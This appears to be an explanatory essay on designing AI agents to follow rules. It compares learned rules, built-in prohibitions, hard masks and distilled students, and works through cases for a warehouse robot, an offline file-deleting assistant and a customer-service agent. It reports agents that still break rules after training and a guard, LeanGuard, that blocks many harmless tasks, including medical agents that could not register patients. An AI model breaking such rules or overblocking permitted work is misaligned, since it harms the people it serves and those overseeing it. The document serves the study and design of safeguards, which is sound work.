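*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare learned rules with built-in prohibitions. Copies of an agent repeatedly choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two actions each time, and only the copies that chose it survive and multiply. A learning agent adjusts its behaviour according to how often each action has earned a reward.

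Suppose people never reward breaking the rule in a certain situation. After $n$ experiences of it, the learning agent still breaks the rule with probability

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive numbers that describe its initial expectations. The probability falls with experience but never reaches zero. If both numbers are 1, the agent breaks the rule 4.5 times on average over its first 139 experiences, and its chance of never doing so is only 0.7%. A built-in prohibition prevents every violation.

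Later training can also undo what the agent has learned, though it does not affect the prohibition. If an agent has 100 experiences that reward following the rule and then trains on rewards for the task alone, it will more likely than not commit its first violation within 12 further experiences.

However, an agent with a built-in prohibition cannot learn that the prohibition is wrong. If people approve of the forbidden action 5% of the time, the learning agent eventually discovers this. Agents with the prohibition all die out the first time people reward that action, which happens after 20 experiences on average. Brennan and colleagues conclude that designers should build in a prohibition only where they are sure of the rule, and otherwise let the agent learn.

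These results hold in a model where the agent has only two actions and cannot ask a person for advice, and where every copy that chooses wrongly dies, which is an extreme penalty. The formula also doesn't give the violation rate of a distilled student, which learns from a teacher's labels rather than by counting rewards. But the student's probability of breaking the rule, like the learning agent's, never quite reaches zero.

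People can also edit a mask outside the agent more easily than a prohibition trained into the model. But they need to find out when the mask is wrong, so engineers should record blocked actions and have a person review some of them.

LeanGuard's tests on DTap show how many harmless tasks an overly broad prohibition can block. The agents had no permission to change data, so the medical agents could not register patients. This was the first obstacle in 992 of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard but failed with it.

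### Missing comparisons

None of these studies tested all four deployments on the same task. In their race-track experiment, Cao and Borrelli compared a permanent filter with students acting alone, but they did not put a student behind the filter or test a learned filter.

For language models, Sankar and colleagues compared an exact check with a guard model but did not train any agents to follow the rules. Tian and colleagues trained their agents by distillation but did not compare them with an exact check. The two studies therefore leave unclear how many violations a check would have prevented in the distilled agents, or how many fewer calls LeanGuard would have blocked if its agents had been trained by distillation.

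The least tested option is a distilled student behind a hard mask. In Yang and colleagues' games, an extra loss term for breaking the rule reduced violations even among shielded agents, which is indirect evidence that teaching the rule helps when a safeguard is present. The path-keeping study tested policies trained by imitation behind a filter, but they learned from ordinary demonstrations, not from a rule-constrained teacher.

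A useful experiment would apply the same mask to the original masked agent and its distilled student, switch the mask off for a small, random share of decisions, and count violations and completed tasks. It would need tens of thousands of trials to show that a violation rate is very low.

### A warehouse robot with limited sensors

A robot carries boxes between shelves and must not drive into people. In the simulator, the teacher's mask uses the exact position of every person, including those behind shelves. The real robot's camera and laser scanner cannot detect people behind shelves, so it cannot compute the same mask.

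It can still enforce a simpler one. A filter can brake for every person the scanner detects and limit the robot's speed at blind corners, which requires only a map. Suppose the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared and sees the last half metre of floor only as it turns. To stop before reaching a person standing there, it must not exceed

$$\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 0.5} = 1.4 \text{ metres per second}$$

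The limit would have to be lower to allow for reaction time or for a person walking toward the robot.

The best choice here is a distilled student behind this filter. The student can learn from signs the filter ignores, such as a parked forklift whose driver is probably nearby. Its training should use situations it reaches with the filter on, and the filter should brake the robot along its planned path instead of steering it aside. If the scanner fails, the robot should stop.

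Keeping a separate check is also normal practice. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) notes that engineers of safety-critical robots rarely trust a learned controller unconditionally. Using the student alone would be reasonable only if its mistakes could not hurt anyone.

### An offline assistant that deletes files

A small language model on a laptop frees disk space by deleting old files. It must keep every file under a legal hold, and it often works without an internet connection.

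If the file's record has a field for legal holds, a short program can read it before each deletion, without a connection or an extra model call. The assistant should have a delete tool that accepts exact file names, not general access to the command line. In the DTap tests, LeanGuard blocked 2,728 general commands because it could not determine what they would do.

Some holds may exist only in text, such as an email asking staff to keep everything about a lawsuit. The assistant has to use its judgement for these. Distillation can improve that judgement, as Tian and colleagues found on familiar kinds of task. But a student that correctly handles 99.9% of such files still has a 39% chance of deleting at least one of 500, if its mistakes are independent.

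Neither the program nor the student can detect a hold that began after the laptop went offline. The delete tool should therefore move files to a separate folder and erase them only after the laptop has reconnected and checked the current list of holds. This delay also gives a person time to recover a file that the student deleted by mistake, although it frees disk space more slowly. The best choice is a distilled student behind the program, with this delay.

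### A server agent whose calls can all be checked

A customer-service agent runs on a company's server. Every refund and change of address goes through the server, which also holds the orders and the customers' confirmations.

This agent should have a hard mask that rejects any call it cannot evaluate and returns a reason for each refusal. Distillation is unnecessary at first. The engineers should measure how often the mask blocks a call, because each block takes time and may leave a task unfinished. With feedback, LeanGuard's agents had about one blocked call in every two runs. If blocked calls slow the service down, the engineers can distil a student that proposes fewer of them and keep the mask.

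The rule against explaining the company's fraud checks needs a different solution, because the agent could break it in an ordinary reply. A distilled student or a guard model that reads the replies would reduce the risk but not remove it. If the agent doesn't need to know how the fraud checks work, the company should keep that information out of the agent's prompt, its training data and the records it can read.
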